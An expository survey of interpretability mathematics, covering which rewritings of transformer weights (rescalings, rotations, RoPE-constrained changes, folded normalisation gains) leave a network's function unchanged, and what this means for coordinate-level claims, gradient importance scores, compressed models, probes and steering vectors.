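Conversely, the group determines the axes. If every member of the group maps a finite set of half-lines to itself, then each half-line in the set must lie along an axis, in its positive or negative direction. The permitted rescalings move a half-line in the direction (1, 1), for instance, to (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and so on, so any set that contains it and is preserved by the group must be infinite. In two or more dimensions, the orthogonal group preserves no non-empty finite set of half-lines, because rotations can carry any half-line to any other.

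Godfrey and colleagues offer this as a possible justification for studying individual neurons. But the theorem uses only the architecture, so it can't show that neurons match human concepts. The researchers tested that separately by comparing vision networks with and without ReLU.

They also ran a test much like the one by Brown and colleagues, but compared rotations with permitted rewritings. They trained a five-layer convolutional network for 50 epochs to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a layer and multiplied its weights and biases, just before the nonlinearity, by either a random member of the ReLU group or a random orthogonal matrix. (In a convolutional network, the matrix mixes channels, the separate feature maps that a layer produces.) Then they froze everything up to and including that layer and trained the later layers for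 another 50 epochs. The accuracy lost in this procedure is the "rotation penalty".

Over ten trials, the penalties were significantly smaller for members of the ReLU group than for orthogonal matrices, as the theory predicts. After a permitted transformation, multiplying the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ restores the original network exactly, so training only has to reach those weights or others that work about as well. After a random rotation, no fixed matrix undoes the change for all inputs. The random permutations and rescalings also disrupt the later layers' inputs, so disruption alone doesn't explain the larger penalty for rotations.

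This network had no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Layers must all use the same A when residual connections join them. Godfrey and colleagues found no similar rule for layers inside a residual block.

### Attention heads

In an attention head, no coordinate-wise nonlinearity comes between the matrices that we want to rewrite. The softmax function, which turns a token's scores into attention weights, acts only after the dot product has combined each query and key into a single number. That score is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, so it depends on the two matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible M,

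(MW_Q)ᵀ((M⁻¹)ᵀW_K) = W_QᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀW_K.

Queries transform like vectors and keys like readouts, so if M multiplies the queries, the inverse transpose of M must multiply the keys.

For example, the query (3, 1) and the key (2, −1) have the score 6 − 1 = 5. With M = diag(10, 1), the query becomes (30, 1) and the key becomes (0.2, −1), but the score is still 5. The key's length falls from 2.24 to 1.02, and the angle between the query and the key grows from 45 to about 81 degrees, so neither the length nor the angle is a property of what the head computes.

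The values have the same freedom. If a token attends to token j with weight aⱼ, the head's output is

W_O(a₁W_V x₁ + a₂W_V x₂ + …) = a₁W_O W_V x₁ + a₂W_O W_V x₂ + …,

because the attention weights are plain numbers. Only the product W_O W_V matters, so we can replace W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ for any invertible N. This N has nothing to do with the M used for the queries, and every head has its own pair. A head's internal coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and a statement such as "coordinate 7 of the value vector tracks gender" describes one of infinitely many equivalent ways to store the weights.

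We can also reorder the heads, since the layer adds up their outputs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that an attention layer has no other rewritings if it has no position information inside its heads, all its matrices have full rank, and no two heads have the same query-key product. Almost all weights meet the last two conditions.

In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) allow only orthogonal changes of basis for queries and keys. This is because they multiply both by the same matrix S, which preserves the dot product only if SᵀS = I. If the keys have their own matrix, it can offset any invertible transformation of the queries.

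### Rotary position embeddings

So far the score hasn't depended on where the tokens are in the text. Many current models supply this information with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which group the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and treat each pair as a plane. For a token at position m, RoPE rotates plane j by the angle mθⱼ, where each plane has its own speed θⱼ. If Rₘ is the combined rotation of all the planes, the score becomes

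(Rₘq)ᵀ(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk,

so only the distance between the tokens matters.

This extra matrix restricts the choice of M. Suppose we multiply the queries by M and the keys by M′. To keep every score, we need MᵀR_τM′ = R_τ for every distance τ. At distance zero, R₀ is the identity, so M′ must be (M⁻¹)ᵀ, as before. Substituting this in, and multiplying both sides on the left by M′, gives

R_τM′ = M′R_τ for every τ.

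So M′ must commute with all the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Yao and colleagues find all such matrices by writing the two coordinates of each plane as one complex number, so that rotating plane j means multiplying by e^(iτθⱼ). If planes 1 and 2 rotate at different speeds, M′ cannot move part of plane 1 into plane 2, because that part would turn at the first plane's speed if rotated before the move and at the second's if rotated after. If all the speeds differ, M′ must therefore act on each plane separately. Within a plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with rotations are rotations combined with a scaling.

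RoPE leaves one angle and one scale free in each plane. A head with 128 coordinates therefore has 128 free numbers, compared with 128² = 16,384 without RoPE. The values don't pass through RoPE, so they keep their full freedom. Tran and colleagues point out that older models that add position vectors to the input also keep the full query-key freedom, because the addition happens before the head's matrices.

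Even this smaller freedom makes the usual measurements on keys unreliable. We can scale keys by 10 in one plane and by 0.1 in another, which changes their lengths and the angles between them. The planes are fixed because each has its own speed, and the amount each plane contributes to the score is fixed too. A claim that a head relies mostly on its slowest plane can therefore be about the function, while a claim about one of the two coordinates in that plane depends on the choice of basis.

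Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further, because several query heads share one key head and so must also share its transformation. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts GD free numbers for a grouped-query layer that uses RoPE, with G key groups and D coordinates per head. A basic layer with H separate heads has HD². With 32 heads, 8 groups and 128 coordinates per head, that is 1,024 instead of 524,288.

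Some models also normalise each query and key before RoPE and multiply its coordinates by learned numbers. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, states that the only change then allowed in each plane is reversing the sign of both coordinates. The normalisation rules out rescaling the planes separately. If the two coordinates of a plane have different learned multipliers, these rule out every rotation except a half-turn.

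### The residual stream

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated a transformer's residual stream by changing every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. If only those matrices acted on the stream, any invertible matrix would work in place of the rotation.

Normalisation further restricts the allowed changes of basis. Without learned weights, RMSNorm computes N(x) = √d · x/‖x‖, where d is the number of coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. After a change of basis M, the next block receives √d · Mx/‖Mx‖. A fixed matrix can recover N(x) from this for every x only if ‖Mx‖ is always the same multiple of ‖x‖. Stretching the first axis by 10 fails this condition. It turns (3, 1) and (1, 3), which have the same length, into (30, 1) and (10, 3), whose lengths are about 30.0 and 10.4. Normalisation then divides the two vectors by different amounts, and no single matrix can correct such differences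 for all inputs.

The condition holds only when M = gQ, where Q is orthogonal and g is an overall scale, which we can take to be positive. RMSNorm then removes the scale and passes the rotation through:

N(gQx) = QN(x).

Li and Shen (2026) use this rule to align separately trained models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They multiply everything that writes to the stream by gQ and undo only Q in the matrices that read from it.

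Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the rewriting is exact for a whole transformer with RMSNorm, so the model can run without the native axes of its residual stream. They used this to shrink models by rotating the stream to its principal components and deleting the directions with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks.

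### Folding in the gains and the mean subtraction

The learned weights in a normalisation layer, called gains, seem to tie the stream to its native axes. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the gain matrix diag(2, 1) into the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). A layer that stores one gain per coordinate can't represent that matrix.

But a linear map comes directly after the normalisation, so we can move the gains into it. If γ is the list of gains and W is the next weight matrix, then

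W(diag(γ)N(x)) = (W diag(γ))N(x).

We store W diag(γ) as the new weight matrix and set every gain to 1. The outputs stay the same, and we can now rotate the stream freely.

LayerNorm needs two more steps, one for its mean subtraction and one for its learned constant β. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of all ones. The full layer is therefore diag(γ)N(Cx) + β. If the next block multiplies this by W and adds a bias b, it receives

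W(diag(γ)N(Cx) + β) + b = (W diag(γ))N(Cx) + (Wβ + b),

so γ goes into the weights and β into the bias.

That leaves C, which singles out the all-ones direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The stream is a sum, so subtracting its mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the embedding and of each block's output separately. We can therefore remove C from LayerNorm by multiplying the embeddings, the output matrices and their biases by C. The stream then always has a mean of zero, and LayerNorm's subtraction does nothing. This loses no information that the model uses, because the original LayerNorm already removed the mean before every block. The result is a transformer with plain RMSNorm and the same outputs, and we can rotate it.

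If we leave the gains where they are, RMSNorm allows us only to reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, provided no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer (Sweeney, 2026, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*). Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair. With LayerNorm, we can only reorder the coordinates or flip all their signs together. Flipping a single sign can change the other outputs too. For example, LayerNorm turns (5, 2, 2) into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), but it turns (−5, 2, 2) into (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71), so all three outputs change sign.

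Sweeney also applied random permitted reorderings and sign flips to seven models. No output score changed by more than about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its output scores by as much as 106.

Both answers are correct, but for different tasks. Copying a list of important coordinates from one stored model to another, gains included, requires Sweeney's smaller group. Claims about the function call for the larger group, because folding the gains into the weights doesn't change the output. The gains are therefore not enough to make a residual-stream coordinate meaningful. The training algorithm can still favour the native axes, and the Adam optimizer is the main suspected cause.

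### Gated MLPs

In many recent models, each MLP neuron has two sets of input weights. The usual version, SwiGLU, computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

and then the output W_down h. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z. Neuron j contributes hⱼ times column j of W_down to the residual stream.

If we multiply row j of W_up by any non-zero number c and divide column j of W_down by c, this contribution doesn't change. An activation of 4 becomes 40 with c = 10 and −4 with c = −1. The size and sign of a gated neuron's activation are therefore conventions. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the gradients of the two sets of weights change by reciprocal factors, so a ranking of neurons by gradient can also change.

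Signs still matter when we compare inputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that a gated neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. The function itself determines that the two inputs push the stream in opposite directions along that vector, but which input we call positive depends on how the vector is stored. A claim such as "this neuron fires positively on French text" is therefore complete only if it also gives the output vector.

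The gate weights can't be rescaled this way. SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76, more than twice as much, so doubling the gate's input changes the shape of the neuron's response. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary ReLU MLP, which has only one input matrix, and that matrix can be rescaled. The scale has to be positive, however, so a ReLU neuron's sign can't be flipped.

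We can also reorder gated neurons if we reorder both input matrices and the output matrix together, but we can't rotate them, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) points out. Either SiLU or the entry-by-entry product alone would prevent it. For example, the product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, the vectors become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their product is (−0.5, 0.5). Rotating the original product would still give (0, 0), so multiplying entry by entry depends on the axes even without an activation function.

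### After the nonlinearity

MLP activations are a more subtle case. Once the network has computed h, only a matrix follows, and for any invertible R

W_down h = (W_down R⁻¹)(Rh).

The neuron axes have no special role in the computation after the nonlinearity. W_down can read out a direction that mixes a hundred neurons as easily as a single neuron. An analyst can therefore describe the activations in any basis and stay consistent with how the network later uses them.

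The restriction comes from the step that produces h. Storing Rh instead would require new input weights that make the nonlinearity produce Rh directly, and for most R none exist. Bento and Seabra (2026) ran into this in *Gauge Quant* when they looked for rotations that would make activations easier to store with fewer bits. In the value-output part of attention, they could merge the rotation fully into the weights on either side. In the MLP, they could merge R⁻¹ into W_down but had to multiply by R as an extra step whenever the model runs. At the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, this added 3.2–5.1% to the MLP block's running time.

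The way the network produces activations can also leave a trace in the data. ReLU outputs are never negative, so in two dimensions all activation vectors lie in a quarter of the plane. If we rotate the recorded vectors by 45 degrees, they lie in a rotated quarter-plane. As long as the data reach its edges, we can recover the original axes without knowing the angle of rotation.

Neuron axes are therefore special because of how the network computes the activations, and not because of how later layers read them.

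### What a claim about one coordinate can mean

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so the length of its keys is a fact about that model even if other weights would give the same function. They answer that this fact concerns the weights and the training run that produced them, and that anyone who wants to generalise it has to show that it recurs in other runs.

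Training can make some weights more likely than others that produce the same outputs. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, is unchanged by rotations but not by most stretches. Bento and Seabra conclude that only orthogonal transformations preserve both the outputs and this penalty. So in a model trained with weight decay, lengths inside a head may be less arbitrary than they would be based on the architecture alone.

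The table below considers only the architecture. In every row, a coordinate's index, such as the 512 in "neuron 512", is just a label that is arbitrary or tied to a particular stored copy of the weights.

| Component | Permitted rewritings | What a claim about one coordinate can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Activations between two matrices, with no nonlinearity | all invertible | nothing about the function |
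| Sigmoid neurons | permutations | the neuron's exact value on each input |
| ReLU neurons | permutations with positive scaling | when the neuron is active, and how strongly on one input relative to another |
| SwiGLU neurons | permutations with non-zero scaling | the same, with a sign that has meaning only together with the output vector |
| MLP activations, as the next matrix receives them | any invertible description, but the earlier weights can't produce most of them | what one neuron computes, but not that later layers use it separately |
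| Queries and keys without RoPE | all invertible, with the inverse transpose for keys | nothing about the function |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | a separate rotation and scaling of each plane | only which plane it belongs to |
| Values inside a head | all invertible | nothing about the function |
| Residual stream, with gains and mean subtraction folded in | orthogonal, with one overall scale | nothing, unless training has made the axis special |
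| Residual stream, with RMSNorm gains left in place | permutations with sign flips | a value in one stored copy of the model, up to its sign |

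## Can a component's importance score change while the network's function stays the same?

Multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant changes the gradients of the head's weights but not the network's outputs. Researchers use the size of those gradients, which measures how steeply the loss (the network's error on a set of examples) changes with the weights, as an importance score. They then prune the network by deleting the lowest-scoring heads. In *Same Function, Different Gradients* (November 2026), Bum Jun Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the function the network computes.

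### How rescaling changes the score

Suppose we multiply a head's query matrix by 3 and divide its key matrix by 3. The queries become three times as large, so changing a key weight by 0.01 changes the attention scores, and therefore the loss, three times as much as before. In general, using a factor of c instead of 3 multiplies the key matrix's gradient by c and divides the query matrix's gradient by c.

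Kim's score S combines the two. Let a be the sum of the squared entries of the key matrix's gradient before rescaling, and b the same sum for the query matrix. Then

S(c)² = ac² + b/c².

For a head with a = b = 1, the squared score is 2 at c = 1 and 9 + 1/9, or about 9.1, at c = 3. If another head has a squared score of 5, rescaling the first head from c = 1 to c = 3 moves it from below the other head to above it, although neither head's function changes.

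The squared score is smallest when c² = √(b/a), where it equals 2√(ab). It grows without limit as c increases or approaches zero, so we can give a head any score above its own minimum. This proves the theorem about rankings. For example, if three heads have minimum squared scores of 2, 5 and 8, we can give them squared scores of 9, 10 and 11 in any order.

The proof requires only that both gradients are non-zero and that we can rescale each component separately. We can do this rescaling for standard attention heads, with or without RoPE, and for SwiGLU neurons. In grouped-query attention, the theorem applies to whole groups rather than single query heads.

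Kim applied the construction to a small language model, DistilBERT, that had been fine-tuned for sentiment classification. Rescaling the twelve attention heads of one layer by factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed their importance ranking. No output score changed by more than 0.00001, and no prediction changed.

### What happens in trained networks

The main experiment consists of 66 audits of seven text classifiers. Each audit rescales either the query and key matrices or the value and output matrices of one layer, using factors from 0.125 to 10 for its twelve heads. Kim checks that the outputs are the same and then compares the three highest-scoring heads before and after rescaling. The median overlap was one head out of three. Two sets of three heads drawn at random from twelve would also typically share one head, so in the median audit the agreement was no better than chance.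 The median was the same for GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large.

A changed ranking can greatly affect the accuracy of the pruned network. In one test, Kim rescaled the queries and keys throughout ELECTRA, another sentiment classifier. In both the original and rescaled versions, Kim ranked all 144 heads together and deleted the 22 with the lowest scores. Accuracy fell from 95.18% to 50.92%, about what guessing would achieve, in the original version, but only to 94.84% in the rescaled version. Eighteen of the deleted heads were the same in both. Pruning removed every head in the last layer of the original version but left two in the rescaled version.

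This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, and the gap is often much smaller. For RoBERTa on the same sentiment task, rescaling the value and output matrices changed which heads were deleted, but the resulting accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. In the ELECTRA case, though, the original weights gave the bad result, so we can't assume that the scaling left by training is the right one for measuring importance.

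### Which scores stay the same

Rewriting the weights without changing the network's function doesn't change the gradient with respect to the input, because the input's coordinates stay the same. Kim confirmed this on an image classifier, where the input gradients before and after rescaling pointed in almost exactly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.99998).

Ablation also avoids the problem. It removes a head's output and measures how much the network's final outputs change. In all 66 audits, the three heads with the largest ablation effects were the same before and after rescaling. Ablation is slower than computing gradients because it requires a separate run of the network for each head.

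An option that takes less computation is to multiply the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient, so that the factors c and 1/c cancel. Many pruning methods already do something similar. Kim notes that this kind of rescaling doesn't change products of weights and gradients, and that a 2019 method by Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig differentiates with respect to a switch on each head rather than the head's weights. The audits' findings therefore apply to raw gradient sizes, not to every score that uses gradients.

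Another remedy is to rescale each head so that its two matrices have equal norms before computing the gradients. With this rescaling, the same heads were deleted from both versions of ELECTRA, though it can't guarantee that they are good heads to delete. Rescaling also corrects for only one scale factor per head, whereas a head without RoPE allows any invertible change of basis.

For that larger set, Kim constructs a score from the product M of the two matrices. Let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. The score is

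‖Π₁Z + ZΠ₂ − Π₁ZΠ₂‖,

where Π₁ projects onto the space of M's possible outputs, Π₂ projects onto the space spanned by its rows, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula keeps the part of Z that small changes to the two matrices can act on. Everything in it depends only on M, which no change of basis inside the head can alter. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses the query-key product for the same reason, to describe heads without running the model on data.

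Kim's score is invariant only under changes inside the head. If we fold the gains of an RMSNorm layer into the query and key matrices, M and Z change by opposite factors in each residual-stream coordinate, and the score generally changes, but the effect of ablating the head stays the same.

Ablation gives a basis-independent importance score only if the component we remove doesn't depend on the basis. A whole head doesn't, but a numbered coordinate inside it may. Suppose M is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, stored as a product BA. If B and A are both the identity, the first internal coordinate contributes the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), whose norm is 1. We get the same M if B has rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) and A has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), but the first coordinate then contributes the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 0), whose norm is about 10. Kim proves that, for any M of rank 2 or more,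 the change caused by deleting one coordinate can have any size from M's smallest non-zero singular value upwards. The same problem arises when researchers rank the internal coordinates of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices.

### Does anyone rescale a network before studying it?

Kim's measurements of eight public text and image classifiers partly support the objection that multiplying a head's queries by 10 is unrealistic. Balancing their heads requires factors between 0.837 and 1.077, or between 0.918 and 1.055 for queries and keys alone. Three epochs of fine-tuning DistilBERT left its typical imbalance unchanged to three decimal places.

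According to the formula for S, such a factor c changes S by at most a factor of c or 1/c, which here means about 20%. Balancing could therefore reverse the ranking of two heads with similar scores, but not of two whose scores differ by more than a factor of about 1.4.

Kim also tested milder factors, between 0.5 and 2. On DistilBERT, the average overlap of the top three heads was 0.79, compared with 0.51 for factors between 0.125 and 10. For a RoBERTa model that detects paraphrases, the milder factors still produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points after pruning. But even this range is much wider than the imbalance in the eight public models, so the experiments don't show that ordinary imbalance alone would change a pruning decision much.

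The objection is weaker for compressed models, because compression tools do rescale weights. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of evenly spaced levels. The largest number determines the spacing, so one very large coordinate makes the rounding coarse for all the others. *QServe* (2024) found that some key coordinates are about ten times larger than most. It divides each key coordinate by the square root of its largest absolute value and multiplies the matching query coordinate by the same factor. Coordinates that RoPE rotates together share a factor, so the method can build the factors into the weights.

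Under this rule, a key coordinate that reaches 100 gets a factor of 10, the largest factor in Kim's main audits. *HiFA4* (2026) measured a value this large, 104.5, for coordinate 51 of one head's keys in the first layer of the language model Qwen3-8B.

Standard software also uses rescaling. In Llama models, the AWQ method rescales value matrices against output matrices and up matrices against down matrices, according to *AWQ Quantization*, vLLM's documentation for a compression tool. Kim audited both pairs. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* lists AWQ and SpinQuant, which uses learned rotations.

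The objection therefore holds when someone compares heads with clearly different scores in an ordinary checkpoint, but not when they compute raw gradient scores after a tool has rescaled the model. Kim states that compression pipelines routinely combine rescaling and scoring, but chose the rescaling factors in the audits by hand, so we don't know how often rescaling changes a decision in practice.

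### Carrying numbered findings over to a compressed model

Compression also affects findings that don't involve gradients. A researcher might report that coordinate 1,512 of the residual stream does X, and someone else might check this in a compressed copy of the model. If the compression method rotated the residual stream, coordinate 1,512 of the copy is a mixture of many original coordinates.

Quantising the vector (21, 1, −1, 1) to 4 bits shows why a method would do this. The 15 levels run from −7 to 7 times the spacing, so the spacing has to be 3 to reach 21, and the other three entries round to zero. One orthogonal transformation turns the vector into (11, 9, 11, 11), which has the same length. The spacing is now only 1.57, and the vector rounds to about (11, 9.4, 11, 11). Undoing the transformation gives roughly (21.2, 0.8, −0.8, 0.8), so the small entries are no longer lost to rounding.

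In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues used rotations to delete coordinates instead of rounding them. When they deleted the columns with the smallest norms without rotating first, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) rose into the thousands after just a few deletions. With the rotation, slicing Llama-2 70B by 25% raised its perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60. Different blocks needed different rotations, so they added a matrix to each residual connection to convert between them. In a sliced model, coordinate 1,512 therefore refers to different directions in different blocks, if slicing hasn't removed it. *QuaRot* (2024) applies the same invariance to 4-bit models, rotating the activations between blocks without deleting any coordinates.

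Bento and Seabra learn the rotations while training continues. Their system, GaugeQuant, adds a penalty on the largest coordinates. This penalty updates only the rotations, and the usual training objective updates the weights. GaugeQuant rotates the values inside each head and, in blocks of 64 neurons, the MLP activations, but not the residual stream. With weights rounded to 4 bits, it lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 7B from 11.16 to 5.45, compared with 4.07 for the unrounded model. The same training without the rotations gave 13.22. These figures come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. When activations were also rounded to 4 bits, GaugeQuant didn't improve the model's average accuracy on five reasoning tasks.

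A finding about a numbered coordinate can still hold after a rotation if we restate it as a claim about a direction. If the rewritten model stores Qx instead of x, with Q orthogonal, then the old coordinate 1,512 equals the dot product of the new vector with column 1,512 of Q. For SliceGPT, we have to do this separately for each block, and we lose any part of the direction that lies in the deleted subspace. GaugeQuant's MLP rotation is easier to handle because the model still computes each neuron's activation before rotating it. A claim about neuron 512 still holds before the rotation, but each coordinate after it mixes 64 neurons.

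Rescaling changes a neuron's values but not its index, so a finding that the neuron exceeds some threshold needs a new threshold. For example, *HiFA4* rescales the queries and keys, which shrinks the large value in Qwen3-8B's key coordinate 51. *VecInfer* (2025) also rotates the keys after rescaling them, so a coordinate in the stored keys no longer corresponds to the original coordinate with the same index.

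All of this requires knowing which transformation the tool applied. If it was a rotation Q that the developer hasn't published, we can estimate Q by running both models on the same inputs and solving for the matrix that maps one set of activation vectors to the other. The inputs need to produce activations that span the space, and rounding in the compressed model makes the estimate approximate.

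## Are directions, angles and subspaces independent of the basis?

Many claims about directions need no coordinates, which is why a finding about a coordinate can be restated as one about a direction. Suppose adding a vector v to a model's activations makes its text more positive. Adding the same vector has the same effect whatever basis it is written in, so the claim "this direction encodes sentiment" can be true in every basis.

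The claim that two directions are similar is different, because it depends on an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Researchers usually use the ordinary dot product and report cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.8. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 instead gives −0.8. As long as two vectors don't lie on one line, some change of basis gives them any chosen cosine between −1 and 1.

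In the residual stream, with the gains folded in, the permitted rotations and overall scaling don't change cosines. Inside attention heads, cosines are much less reliable. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys and chooses them by their cosines with other keys. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can make it delete different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys by how much the attention score changes, on average, when one replaces the other:

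d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q. Queries and keys transform in opposite ways, so this distance stays the same.

A cosine between directions from different layers of the residual stream is also well defined, because the same rotation applies to every layer. But a property's direction can change with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that, in four models, the cosine between a steering direction's versions at two different layers was about 0.5 when the layers were two apart and close to chance when they were eight apart. One exception was the direction for a risk-taking persona, which still had a cosine of 0.4–0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart. To compare two properties, it is therefore safer to compute the cosine within each layer and average the results than to average the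 vectors across layers first.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a readout trained to detect a concept. It gives an activation vector h the score wᵀh. A steering vector v is a displacement added to h to change the model's behaviour. The probe's weights w and the steering vector v have the same number of entries, but they transform by different rules when the basis changes.

Suppose a probe's weight vector w and a steering vector v are both (1, 1). Adding v raises the probe's score by 2, and the cosine between w and v is 1. If we multiply the first activation coordinate by 3, v becomes (3, 1), and w becomes (0.33, 1) to keep the probe's scores unchanged. Adding v still raises the score by 2, but the cosine is now 0.6. The steering vector's effect on the probe is the same in any basis, but whether the two vectors point the same way depends on the basis.

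Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns every probe into a steering vector consistently in all bases is the one that always returns zero. In two dimensions, for example, a probe that reads the first coordinate doesn't change when we stretch the second axis or add a multiple of the first coordinate to the second. Its steering vector would have to stay the same under both changes too, but only the zero vector does. Anyone who uses probe weights for steering is therefore relying on an inner product, usually the ordinary dot product.

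Steering vectors computed as the difference between class averages are often compared with those from logistic regression. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between them of 0.94–0.99 in three of four cases, and 0.80 in the fourth, honesty in a Qwen model.

Even in a fixed basis, the best probe can be a poor steering vector. Suppose one unit carries a concept plus noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second unit cancels the noise. But changing the concept moves activations along (1, 0), so steering with (1, −1) would also push the second unit, which is unrelated to the concept. Multiplying (1, −1) by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a multiple of (1, 0). This conversion works in any basis, because a covariance matrix turns a readout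 into a vector.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much the difference matters in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used the directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within each class. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for noise, and a very large λ gives Δμ itself. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

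For truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best when λ was about one to three times the average variance per coordinate. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to Δμ. On truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 21–64% of Δμ's steering effect. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ. The best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. It is less clear how much better than Δμ a direction can steer, because an advantage of 27–56% on sentiment shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched.

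The term λI makes these directions depend on the stored coordinates. Without it, Σ⁻¹Δμ transforms as a readout, and Δμ alone transforms as a vector. The directions in between follow neither rule when the activations are stretched, so rescaling the activations could change the best value of λ.

The two rules also matter when we move directions between models. If a matrix M maps the activations of model A to those of model B, a steering vector v becomes Mv. Moving a probe w from A to B requires a map N from B back to A, and the probe becomes Nᵀw. Using these rules, Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the target's effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The maps may account for some of that loss.

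Probes seem to steer poorly because they use directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on those layers. Steering improved substantially, especially in early and middle layers, and detection stayed largely the same.

### How the training method ties a probe to the basis

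Even if we only use a probe to make predictions, the way we train it can make those predictions depend on the basis. Fitting a linear probe without a penalty means searching through all weighted sums of the coordinates. An invertible change of basis doesn't change this set of functions, so if there is a single best function, we get the same one in either basis.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which only orthogonal transformations preserve. Suppose two units have identical values throughout the training data, and the probe has to reproduce that value. With a very small penalty, ridge gives each unit a weight of about 0.5. If we multiply the first unit by 3 and refit the probe, the weights become 0.3 and 0.1, which correspond to 0.9 and 0.1 in the old units. The predictions on the training data stay the same, but on a new input where the first unit was originally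 1 and the second 0, the prediction changes from 0.5 to 0.9.

The lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights instead, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A rotation changes this sum, so if a lasso probe uses only three coordinates, the concept is easy to read from those axes but may require more coordinates in another basis.

| Probe | Changes of basis that preserve its predictions |
|---|---|
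| No penalty, with a unique best solution | all invertible |
| Ridge | orthogonal |
| Ridge, after scaling each coordinate to the same variance | permutations with scaling |
| Lasso | permutations with sign flips |
| Best single neuron, with a freely chosen threshold | permutations with scaling |

The first row applies less often than one might expect. A layer may have thousands of coordinates while a researcher has only a few hundred labelled examples. Many probes then separate the classes perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker note that, in this case, a logistic probe approaches the direction with the widest margin between the classes as its penalty shrinks to zero. That margin is a Euclidean distance, so stretching the space can change which probe is found, even when the penalty is close to zero.

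### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for an inner product that reflects meaning. They study the last step of a language model, where the context x has a vector λ(x), each token y has an unembedding vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). For any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, we can replace γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x). This adds the same amount to every token's score, so the probabilities don't change. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't single out the ordinary dot product.

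This ambiguity is a property of the loss, not of the whole architecture. In a transformer, λ(x) is the output of the last normalisation layer, which can't produce most of the transformed versions of λ(x).

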